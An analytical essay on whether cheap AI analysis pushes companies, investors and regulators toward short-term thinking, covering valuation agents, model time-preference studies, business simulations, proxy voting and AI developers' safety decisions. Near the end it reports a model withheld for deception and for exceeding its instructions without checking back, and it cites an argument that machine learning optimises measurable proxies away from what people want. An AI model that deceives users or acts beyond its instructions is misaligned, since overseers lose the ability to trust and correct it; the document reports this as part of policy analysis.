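In *DBOT*, Dhar and Sedoc (2025) built a system that tries to value companies the way the valuation expert Aswath Damodaran does, who has published thousands of company valuations. GPT-4o agents gather accounts, news and analysts' estimates, then feed them into Damodaran's spreadsheet. The main inputs are sales growth, profit margins, the cost of capital and how much a company must invest to grow. A valuation takes a few minutes, so the system could value every company in the S&P 500 in a day.

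In November 2024, DBOT valued BYD, a Chinese maker of electric cars, well above its share price. It assumed that annual sales of electric cars worldwide would rise from about 8 million to 60 million by 2040. Damodaran called the report well done "for the most part" but found it wordy. He said he would have started by asking whether drivers might move to electric cars more slowly than forecast, what the Chinese government will do, and whether BYD will end up confined to the cheaper half of the market. Dhar and Sedoc say that DBOT cannot yet come up with questions like these on its own.

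The three questions matter more for 2035 than for next year. Whether hybrids make a comeback, for example, will have little effect on BYD's sales over the next two quarters but a large effect on the value of its shares. DBOT's highest valuation across its scenarios was only about 12% above its lowest, a narrow range for a company whose value depends on a market fifteen years away. The system did the calculations for a long-term valuation cheaply but left out much of the uncertainty.

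DBOT was more consistent than ChatGPT, which reversed its advice on BYD and Nvidia within minutes when Dhar and Sedoc reworded the question. That consistency doesn't make DBOT accurate, and Dhar and Sedoc also got it to write persuasive optimistic and pessimistic reports on BYD from the same numbers. BYD's shares had risen by the time they published, but that is one result over five months. They argue that investors could backtest DBOT, but GPT-4o's training data includes text about the past, so a backtest could partly measure recall instead of forecasting ability.

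DBOT is the best example of AI making long-term analysis cheaper, but it is old. Dhar and Sedoc noticed better reasoning in the newer models they tried in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. A researcher could test in a week whether a current model would ask Damodaran's questions unprompted.

### What models favour when they choose

Models could also shorten horizons through their own biases, however accurate they are. Chen, Green and colleagues gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for groups of ten shares and asked it to rank them by next week's return. It put the most weight on the latest weeks. Individual shares tend to reverse after a good or bad week, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly when asked to forecast the whole market. The most effective prompt change reduced the bias by about 30%.

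This test covers one-week forecasts, so it does not show that models neglect the distant future. But GPT-4o behaved similarly when the researchers relabelled the numbers as changes in quarterly cash flow. Investors who relied on an AI model that gives too much weight to the latest quarter would react more strongly to that quarter's results, which in Stein's model leads managers to cut more long-term spending.

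Some models, however, appear more patient than people when tested directly on patience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave small versions of Alibaba's Qwen model a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. Under the formula psychologists usually fit to such answers, a typical person in the comparison would value $100 in thirty days at about $72 today, while the models would value it at $87 or more.

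The questionnaire covers delays of up to about six months. If the formula held for five years, which is a big assumption, even these models would value the example project's return at between 20 and 50 instead of 136, and would turn the project down.

The models' patience was also unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a smaller Qwen model less patient and a larger one more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged thinking about the future. A model's time horizon may therefore depend largely on what its user asks for, so a fund that asks for next quarter's best-performing stocks may get short-term analysis.

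Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models would take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money was needed within one to five years. Only the smaller payment would arrive in time, but the main Qwen model chose the larger one about half the time. The leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did too, but they used a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

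Models lean most strongly towards the long term when they give business advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, to choose between short-term and long-term performance for a company. Nearly all favoured the long term, however urgent the company's situation. The researchers attribute this to the models' training text, in which long-term thinking sounds admirable.

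A good adviser would reject the example project if it paid off in year ten, so an adviser that always recommends the long term is not a remedy for short-termism. The lean toward the long term also depended on how the question was presented. In further tests on GPT-5, reversing the order of the options changed its answers more than any other prompt change tested. Advice that depends on which option comes first would not help a board much, whichever way it leaned.

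### Running a simulated company for 500 days

Some researchers test decisions instead of forecasts. In *CEO-BENCH*, a test that Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu released in June 2026, each model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model sets prices, advertising, research and much else. The company pays costs immediately, but the benefits of research or better service may take weeks to appear. Models cannot see how satisfied customers are and must infer it from sales, cancellations and social media. The score is the cash left on the last day. Each of the 16 models played three times, and the table shows results for some of the models.

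| Player | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no AI model | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only the top three models finished with more than they started with, and none beat a rule that kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers tried many versions of the rule in the simulator and kept the best. But the bankruptcies show that even strong models were unreliable. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu estimate that a company could in principle have ended with around $2.2 billion.

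If AI models were good at short-term decisions but bad at long-term ones, they should do better in a shorter game. In a 50-day version, every model the researchers tested ended with less cash than it started with. The researchers conclude that models are also weak at pursuing a short-term goal. That may be too harsh, because a company with no customers could need to spend more than it earns for 50 days even under a good manager. Either way, the results don't show a short-term advantage.

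Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the models that forecast their cash four weeks ahead most accurately early in the game, were also among those that made the most money over 500 days. The comparison covers only five models, but it suggests that AI models that are better at short-term tasks also tend to be better at long-term ones. In the two-task model of analysts, by contrast, effort spent on one kind of task leaves less for the other.

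The scoring rewards a kind of short-termism. Customers are worth nothing after day 500, so a model gains by running the company down towards the end. GPT-5.6 Sol's customer base fell to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8's did so around the middle of the game. Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week and made the most money, so the other two may have run their companies down too early even for the purpose of maximising their scores. A company that told an AI agent to maximise year-end cash should expect similar behaviour.

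Newer models have done better in a different game. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) put eight AI-run companies in one market for 500 days. Over 24 games, GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000 and never went bankrupt, while a fixed rule lost $47,000. Three of the eight models made money on average, and the other five did worse than the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the rule here after losing to the one in CEO-Bench, so some of the apparent progress comes from the change of game and rule. Yan and colleagues chose their rule in separate trial markets, which makes the comparison fairer.

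Neither game has a human player, but *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, a March 2026 test of managing a company's money, had two experts play under the same conditions as the models. Both experts survived to the end and scored nearly twice as much as the best model, while only 16% of the models' attempts survived. These results are from before GPT-6. The best model was a small Qwen model that beat a Qwen model more than forty times its size, so the test may measure something other than general ability.

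The longest research projects in CEO Arena typically take about five months. Unlike the manager of a ten-year drug programme, managers in these games see the results of most decisions several times before the game ends.

### Few long-run outcomes to learn from

Companies' fortunes are linked, so a thousand companies give far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in forecasts for any two companies have a correlation of 0.1, because recessions and interest rates affect both. A thousand companies then provide about as much evidence as ten unrelated ones. Over forty years, that gives about 1,600 independent outcomes for next-quarter forecasts and about 80 for five-year forecasts.

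The difference affects both training and scoring. Someone who calls the direction of earnings correctly 60% of the time is clearly doing better than chance after 1,600 outcomes, because the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. After 80 outcomes, the margin is about 11 points, and the 60% could be luck. Starting a new five-year period every year does not help much, because periods that start a year apart share four of their five years.

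Tests of language models face a stricter limit, because they can count only outcomes from after the model's training data end. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023, because by July 2025 they could score a full year of its forecasts, while newer models had too few results. If a model's training data end in early 2026, its first five-year forecast can't be scored until 2031. Even then, a thousand companies would provide only about ten independent outcomes, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

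### Whether better reasoning can get round this

A forecaster can say something useful about a company like BYD without having watched many similar companies grow for fifteen years, because long-run value depends on factors with more historical examples, such as how often fast growth lasts ten years or how margins change when rivals arrive. Dhar and Sedoc describe how superforecasters begin with such base rates before they look at the details. A language model has read about far more companies than any analyst, and AI is good at tasks like finding the right precedent. But writers cover companies that became famous or failed spectacularly much more than ordinary ones, so its estimates of what usually happens could be skewed.

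When outcomes are scarce, models can also learn from experts' reasoning, as DBOT tries to do, but they also learn the experts' mistakes. Damodaran, the expert DBOT imitates, has said that he sold Nvidia and Facebook too early. Researchers can also train models on simulated companies, generating as many 500-day histories as they like. But these models learn to plan in the simulator's economy, and nobody has shown that this improves forecasts of real companies.

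Researchers could backtest a model on outcomes it hasn't seen by training it only on text from before a certain date. A model trained on nothing written after 2010 could forecast 2015, and researchers could check its forecasts today. But it would have much less training data than current models, so its failure would not show that current models would fail.

All of these methods could produce better long-range forecasts, but none of them lets an investor check one quickly. Li and colleagues argue that AI moves the difficulty from processing information to judging the output. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was little help with that, because it did not fall for forecasts made after the model's training data ended, even though the errors grew. Investors can check within a year whether an AI tool is good at forecasting next-quarter earnings, but a tool that forecasts five years ahead has no track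 record for its first five years, and customers have to take its quality on trust until then. Funds might therefore buy the near-term tool first even if AI were equally good at both.

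## Companies' own use of AI in research, disclosure and shareholder votes

Companies can use cheaper analysis too. If AI makes long projects cheaper or less risky, it could offset some of the pressure that near-term information puts on managers. AI also changes how companies write their reports, how closely outsiders can watch managers, and how large shareholders vote.

### A cost now and a gain two years later

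Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured how much US listed companies invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 by the share of their employees with AI skills, whom they identified in a large database of résumés. The main sample leaves out technology companies, so the results are about AI adoption in industries such as manufacturing, finance and retail.

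Companies whose share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation more over the eight years had about 20% more growth in sales and 22% more in market value. They also had about 13% more trademarks, which companies register when new products are ready to sell, and about 23% more product patents.

Sales started to rise only two to three years after a company invested in AI, but the pay of its new AI staff would normally have reduced profit immediately. These companies also increased their research spending. Their managers therefore accepted an immediate cost for a later gain, despite quarterly reports and market pressure.

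The companies had not been growing faster before they invested, which makes it less likely that growth caused the hiring. Babina and colleagues also used an instrument like one of Huang and You's, a company's ties to universities that were already strong in AI research, and confirmed the effect on sales. The estimates for trademarks and product patents were positive, but they were statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for companies' earlier growth.

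Babina and colleagues think AI lowers the cost of developing products. If so, companies could resist investors' short-termism more easily. In the example project from the first section, a manager who cares only about today's share price will go ahead if investors credit at least 73% of the payoff. If AI cut the project's cost from 100 to 70, 51% would be enough. If AI instead brought the payoff forward from year five to year three, the threshold would fall to 63%.

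The study is less informative about research that takes ten years to pay off, because trademarks mostly record products that are about to go on sale. The gains from AI also went mainly to companies that were already large. Their managers may need the least help, since the earlier evidence suggests that market pressure does most of its damage at smaller listed companies.

*AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, compares the patents of companies that installed AI products with those of companies that had not, using data on 2,600 US listed companies between 2011 and 2021. After installing AI, adopters obtained more patents, and a larger share of these built on technology the company already had, which could mean safer projects that pay off sooner. But the patents were also more original, drew on more distant fields and received more citations, so the companies don't seem to have given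 up ambitious work. Their slides, *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (2026), report a productivity gain of about 9% for adopters, whereas Babina and colleagues found none.

### Research where the data are

AI could also steer researchers towards problems that suit it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner.

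The researchers compared the range of subjects by using a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point, with similar papers close together. They then sampled AI papers and other papers in the same discipline and measured how far each sample spread from its centre. The AI papers' spread was 4.6% smaller. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more researchers were working on the same problems separately.

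The study found that topics with more available data attracted more AI work, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference. Huang and You give a similar reason for AI funds' interest in the next year's earnings, and the venture investors Bonelli studied shifted towards familiar start-ups in much the same way.

The 4.6% compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, because AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists dropped unusual subjects to work with AI. Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, since two papers on unrelated diseases will look more alike if both abstracts describe a neural network. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data predate large language models, though early results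 from the newer period look similar.

A subject with plenty of data can also be a long-term one. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a large stock of known structures, and drugs that rely on its predictions will take many years to reach patients. The Nature study is better evidence that AI favours established problems than that it favours quick ones. For a company the two may overlap, because a research director can show early progress more easily on a problem with good data. The study did not test whether that happens, and the papers it covers are not a sample of corporate research.

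### How companies write for software

Companies know that software reads their filings. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) counts an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Such addresses made 39% of downloads of annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's website in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Of the ten that downloaded most, half belonged to hedge funds known for trading by computer, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

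In a comparison of 324,607 filings, companies that could expect more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process. A one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine downloads went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Much of this is harmless formatting. The NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of tags that let a program recognise a table.

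Changes in wording are more worrying. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and investors' software began to use it. Companies whose reports were read by many machines then used fewer of these words than companies with few machine readers. Until 2010, use of these words had followed the same trend in both groups. Their use of negative words from an older, general-purpose dictionary did not change in this way, so the companies are unlikely to have just had better news to report. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, reports from companies with more AI-equipped investors also became less negative, as measured by BERT.

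The effect was stronger at companies that would soon need to raise money and weaker at those facing a high risk of lawsuits. Managers also adapted their speech, sounding more positive and excited on conference calls when their companies had more machine readers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*.

These results show that managers respond to how software rates them, which is a premise of the argument about short-termism. But the results concern wording, and a company can delete "loss" from a report without cutting any research. Loughran and McDonald also listed words that express uncertainty, such as "contingency", and weak commitment, such as "possibly" and "could". Companies with more machine readers became more averse to these words too after 2011, which bears more directly on the long term.

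An honest account of what might happen in fifteen years uses many such words. A company that avoids them may say less about distant prospects and risks, leaving investors with less to study even if their tools were good at long-range judgement. But Cao and colleagues did not sort the missing words by the period they referred to, so they may have come mostly from remarks about the next quarter. Companies also have a reason to keep warning investors about what could go wrong, because those warnings help protect them from lawsuits.

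Word lists are also crude compared with current language models, which can recognise bad news in cheerful language, so swapping one word for another is less useful. These models may be harder to mislead, but managers can now test a draft on the same kind of model before they publish it. Cao and colleagues cite reports that investor relations departments already used algorithms in this way. Their download data end in 2017, so they cannot show whether investors or managers now have the advantage.

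### Judging managers' horizons from their reports

Studies of Chinese listed companies have linked AI adoption to less managerial myopia. This is limited evidence against the claim that AI shortens horizons, because the studies often measure myopia by the language in the section of the annual report where managers discuss the business. Researchers typically count short-term expressions such as "as soon as possible" and divide by the length of the text.

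Text analysis of company reports captures real differences in how short-termist managers are. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term thinking, long-term costs*, applied it to Chinese companies' reports from 2001 to 2021 and found that companies with more myopic managers produced less green innovation, measured by patents. Patents are a useful check on the method because managers cannot produce them by choosing different words. The study did not set out to test AI adoption.

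This measure of myopia becomes unreliable when the cause under study, here the use of AI, can also change the text. Suppose that a 10,000-word discussion contains ten short-term expressions, a share of 0.10%. If the company starts drafting its report with AI and the discussion grows to 12,500 words with the same ten expressions, the share falls to 0.08%. The measure then shows a 20% fall in myopia, although the company's plans have not changed. Cao and colleagues found that some companies write for machine readers, and such companies could produce the same result on purpose.

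Some researchers also infer AI adoption from company reports, and must separate real use from talk. A company that wants to look modern may mention AI more often and the next quarter less often. Measured AI adoption could then rise as measured short-termism falls, even if managers make decisions the same way as before.

Talk about the near term is also different from short-termism, which requires a loss of long-run value. A company that rushes to repair a faulty product "as soon as possible" is probably serving its owners well. A more convincing test, like those in the American studies, would be whether companies that adopt AI become less likely to cut research when they are about to miss an earnings forecast. Without such a test, the Chinese results are weak evidence in either direction.

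### Outside data as a check on managers

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from alternative data. In *Big Data as a Governance Mechanism*, Zhu (2019) studied what happened to companies when investors could buy data about their sales from outsiders. One source sold satellite images and the other sold records of online purchases. Both mostly covered companies that sell directly to consumers, which Zhu compared with economically related companies that were less exposed to the data.

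Share prices came to contain more information about future earnings, especially at companies where sophisticated investors had the most to gain from research. Managers made less use of private information when trading their own company's shares, presumably because the price already reflected more of what they knew. The companies also invested more efficiently, which Zhu described in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton as better decisions both to invest and to divest.

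The short-termism debate tends to overlook divesting. Suppose a retailer plans new stores that cost 100 and will bring in only 80, because shoppers have begun to stay away. Its managers may want to build them anyway, since a larger company usually means more pay and status. If investors can see that the car parks are emptying, the share price will fall, which gives managers who own shares a reason to drop the plan. Dropping it cuts investment by 100 and leaves the owners 20 better off, but a researcher who looked only at spending might mistake the cut for short-termism.

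Gigler and colleagues' model allows for this benefit, since frequent reports deter managers from projects they privately expect to fail. Zhu's study suggests that for consumer companies the benefit outweighed any loss from abandoned long-term projects, at least by her measures of efficiency. Her evidence also concerns what companies did, unlike the results on analysts' forecasts.

How widely this finding applies depends on what "efficient" means. Zhu's 2018 doctoral thesis, an earlier version of the work, measured investment efficiency in various ways. Researchers commonly estimate how much a company should invest given its growth opportunities and treat any deviation from that amount as inefficient. This measure is good at detecting when a retailer has opened too many stores, but it could miss a company that dropped a ten-year research programme whose value never showed up in its sales growth.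 Retailers also do little research, and satellite images mainly help investors to judge shops. Counting cars in car parks would not help them judge a drug developer with nothing on sale, the kind of company for which the forecaster model predicts trouble.

The finding is in tension with Huang and You's result on Tobin's Q but doesn't directly contradict it, because Zhu examined the arrival of particular data, while Huang and You examined funds that hired AI experts. Zhu's result on investment is also firmer, because the weaker link between investment and share price in Huang and You's study doesn't show whether investment got better or worse.

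Bonelli and Foucault, who studied the same kind of satellite data, found that some traditional fund managers sold all their shares in the companies that the satellites covered. Those companies might feel the loss of the managers' judgement only years later. Zhu told the interviewer that one could think of her paper as a study of daily reporting, but that only investors who can pay large sums get the data. She added that her results don't settle whether companies should report more or less often.

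Li, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Alternative Data as an External Governance Mechanism*, found that online sales figures from an independent vendor could be used to detect false accounts at Chinese companies before 2018, when the public had no access to the figures. Once the data became public, the link between fraud and the warning sign in the data weakened. Companies may have stopped overstating sales that anyone could check, or some may have learned to inflate their online sales, just as companies learned to avoid negative words.

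### Software that advises on shareholder votes

Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay, mergers and proposals from other shareholders. Investment firms cast most of these votes for their clients, and a large firm may hold shares in thousands of companies. Many therefore buy recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that research the questions on the ballot and often handle the voting. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment firms, calls the result a small oligopoly in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026). He traces it to a habit of voting on everything, which grew out of a 1988 letter from the US Department of Labor and a 2003 SEC rule.

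A December 2025 executive order directed the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers, and some investment firms have started to look for alternatives. JPMorgan planned to use an AI platform called Proxy IQ in 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2026) summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, work that proxy advisers used to do.

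The SEC has encouraged this, within limits. Daly called AI tools a "compelling opportunity" for firms with large portfolios but said they should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He suggested that AI could read the documents and make recommendations based on a firm's own stated principles, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices* reports.

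Cheap AI analysis could matter most for index funds. They hold a company for as long as it stays in the index, so they have a reason to care about its distant future, but they charge low fees and can't afford to study every holding. If 3,000 companies each put ten questions to a vote and a careful decision takes an hour, a fund needs 30,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time for a year. If AI reduced the hour to six minutes of human checking, two people could do it. Patient shareholders could then afford the monitoring that protects long-term projects in von Thadden's model.

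On 2 December 2026 the SEC made it easier for investment firms to vote less on behalf of clients that follow a passive strategy. Under its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, a firm may agree with such a client, who must give informed consent, not to vote at all, to vote only "abstain", or to vote only on certain matters. According to Almazora (2026), *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, the guidance also approves of mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's own investors decide.

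If index funds stop voting, the effect on horizons depends on which shareholders still vote. Suppose that index funds hold 30% of a company, short-term funds 20% and other shareholders 50%. If everyone votes, short-term funds have 20% of the votes. Without the index funds, they have 29%. Mirror voting gives the same result, because the index funds copy the split among everyone else, but it helps companies reach the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. The SEC cites a 2026 estimate by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy that about 3% of meetings would fall short without index funds.

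However, the SEC's definition of a passive strategy also includes quantitative and systematic strategies, so some funds that trade by algorithm, including AI funds with short horizons, could give up their votes too. Whether the balance shifts towards short-term shareholders depends on which of these groups uses the new freedom more, and the guidance is only days old. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that SEC Chairman Paul Atkins stressed a day later that firms which do vote remain responsible for their decisions and should rely less on any single source of advice.

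Shareholders can also put their own proposals on the ballot, which is one way to raise a long-term risk that managers would rather not discuss. In September 2026, the SEC published proposed changes to the rules for shareholder proposals. If few proposals about long-term risks reach a vote, AI that reads every proposal well will be of little use for those risks.

### Would machine reading favour what is easy to measure?

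A voting policy has to turn a judgement into criteria. A typical one might oppose a pay plan if the chief executive's pay rose while the company's three-year share return lagged behind its competitors'. Software can check this for 3,000 companies in seconds. A rule for whether the board is spending enough to prevent an accident that might happen in 2040 is much harder to write, because the company may publish nothing relevant and nobody will know the right answer for years. If investment firms relied on criteria that software can check, managers would have more reason to meet those criteria, much as they learned to avoid the words on Loughran and McDonald's list.

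None of the studies above tests this for votes. Cao and colleagues show that managers adapt to machine readers, and Hao and colleagues show that AI work is concentrated where data are plentiful. Together these effects might favour near-term criteria in the boardroom, but that is a guess.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI would make shareholder voting more short-termist. Proxy advisers already apply standard policies to thousands of companies, so AI would rarely replace a person who thinks hard about each vote. Unlike a checklist, a language model can take account of a full sustainability report or meeting transcript, and an investment firm can tell it to give weight to risks decades away. Models also tended to favour the long term in Romasanta and colleagues' tests, but their answers were sensitive to the order of the options, which would be a serious fault in a tool that recommends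 how to vote.

AI could also make votes more or less alike. Each firm can give the software its own principles, so a few advisers' views would no longer become rules for the whole industry, as Daly complains they do now. But if most firms use one of three or four leading models, the models' shared tendencies could replace the advisers' policies as a source of uniformity.

Researchers could start to test this now. US mutual funds have to publish their votes every year, so researchers should be able to compare how JPMorgan's funds voted before and after Proxy IQ with how similar funds that kept their proxy advisers voted over the same period. The most useful votes would be those where near-term and long-term interests plausibly differ, such as votes on how many years of performance a company uses to assess its chief executive. A quicker experiment would give a model pairs of ballot questions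 that differ only in when the benefit arrives and how large it is, with the amounts set so that both are worth the same today. A model with no bias toward the near or long term would support both equally often.

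## What this implies for steering long-horizon technology risks

The evidence on cheap AI analysis comes from companies and their investors, so applying it to governments or to the companies that build advanced AI is extrapolation. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI makes public decisions more short-sighted. The question matters because some technologies could do their worst harm years after the decisions that cause or prevent it. Carbon emissions are a familiar example, and advanced AI may be another.

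### Short horizons and easy measurements

The worry has a well-known precedent in climate policy. Carney (2015), in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a speech to insurers as Governor of the Bank of England, argued that the worst damage lies beyond the horizon of most people who could prevent it. That horizon is two to three years for monetary policy, usually three to five for credit ratings, and about a decade for financial stability policy. Business and political cycles are short too. Early action costs less, because warming depends on total emissions over time, but today's decision-makers have little direct reason to take it.

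A central bank that ignores what happens in 2060 is not quite short-termist as defined here, because it is following its mandate and the loss falls on future generations rather than on the bank.

Carney thought better information would be a large part of the solution. He wanted companies to publish their emissions and their plans for a low-carbon economy, governments to indicate a range for future carbon prices, and stress tests to show how businesses would cope. Cheap analysis should help with this, because carbon dioxide emissions today are a fairly good guide to damage decades from now, so investors can compare companies' emissions without having to forecast 2060.

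Advanced AI has no standard measure equivalent to the tonne. Some laws set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company meets legal requirements, uses these thresholds. OpenAI's own, broader safety framework does not depend on them. The amount of computing roughly indicates how capable a model might be, but not whether it will deceive its users.

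Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reason for this worry in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this won't show whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between progress on easily measured goals and on other goals, because it can try far more strategies than people can. He expects companies, police forces and lawmakers to keep improving on their measures while the measures drift away from what people care about. In the same way, an AI regulator could reduce the number of reported incidents, which it can count every month, without lowering the chance of a disaster in 2040.

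Christiano's essay argues without data and predates today's language models. The studies of company filings support one part of his argument, since managers changed their wording once software began counting negative words. Christiano also expects people to keep improving their measures for a while, and AI could help them do that for longer than he assumed.

### Which of the four links carry over

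The argument that cheap analysis leads to short-termism starts with AI lowering the cost of near-term information more than that of long-term information. This probably holds for public bodies too. A regulator can use AI to sort complaints, incident reports and test results, and soon see whether it sorted them well. AI can also summarise the technical literature on a risk twenty years away, but the regulator can't check the conclusions nearly as quickly.

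The shift of attention towards the near term could be stronger in government than in finance. An investment firm can hire more analysts when the work is worth it, as Crouzet and colleagues assume, but a regulator usually has a fixed budget. If AI triples the number of incident summaries, the people reading them may be the ones who were supposed to think about the next decade. But officials don't earn fees for good quarterly results, so they lack one of funds' main reasons for chasing quick information.

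Ministries have no share price, so the third link does not literally apply to them. This has a drawback as well as a benefit. Investors can profit from studying what others neglect, but an official who warns of a neglected risk earns nothing from being right. If the warning prevents the harm, nobody may ever know it was right.

Legislators plausibly respond to near-term pressure as managers do, but this is hard to show. Roe remarks in his Project Syndicate essay that American politicians avoid even suggesting higher fuel taxes, whose costs voters would feel at once. This is one example, and the evidence here includes no studies of legislators comparable to those of managers' earnings targets and vesting shares.

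The research on corporate investment is easiest to extend to AI developers, because they are companies with investors, managers and boards. But AI developers make decisions about harms that would fall mostly on other people, and the research was not designed to study such decisions.

### The scoring problem

A forecaster who answers 20 one-week questions every week has 5,200 graded answers after five years, while one who answers 20 ten-year questions every week has none. The first 20 ten-year answers can be graded in year ten, and the rest over the following five years. A government office can use past results to choose the better weekly forecaster, but it has to take the ten-year forecaster on trust, as investors do with long-range AI tools.

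Forecasts of disasters are harder still to check, because usually nothing happens. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 99 to 90. It would take 32 independent questions like this, all ending without a catastrophe, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know much sooner whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

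Forecasting researchers have known about this for years. In a survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), seven of nine experts rated the importance of the question of how well long-term forecasting can work at 4 or higher, but it ranked last for feasibility. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, rarely had questions running longer than two years.

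The lack of graded answers matters less when the danger is close, so it may be a smaller problem for AI than for the climate. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes for OpenAI that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that this is speeding up parts of AI development. If the most serious AI risks are two or three years away, forecasters can build a useful record on questions of six months to two years.

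### AI developers as a test case

A developer pays for safety work now, while many of the benefits come later and go to others. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports that the company's monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead and that release cycles will get longer. An investor can see a cost like that within a quarter. Finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that they might cut similar spending, such as research and maintenance, to meet an earnings target.

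On 28 September, OpenAI nevertheless confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its rival Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, Yicai). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

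This delay counts against the idea that competition and investors always push safety aside, but it is weaker evidence about long-horizon risks. OpenAI's own tests found the faults before the release, and those faults would have harmed its customers, and so its reputation, within weeks. A carmaker that holds back a car with faulty brakes is in a similar position. A danger that no current test detects, and that would take ten years to appear, would not have stopped the release. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

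Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the company's growth. The vesting study by Edmans and colleagues is a reason to ask when those people can sell their shares. If researchers had the dates, they could check whether developers release models sooner, or with less testing, when large amounts of stock are about to vest. There are so few leading developers that researchers could detect only a large effect.

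The effect of a stock market listing is also uncertain. Asker and colleagues found little sign of short-termism among the largest listed companies, so a listing would probably not stop a company of Alphabet's size from funding research that it expects to profit from. This reasoning doesn't extend to safety spending, because much of its value never shows up in the company's accounts. Private AI developers may be short-termist too, because they also need to raise large sums from investors.

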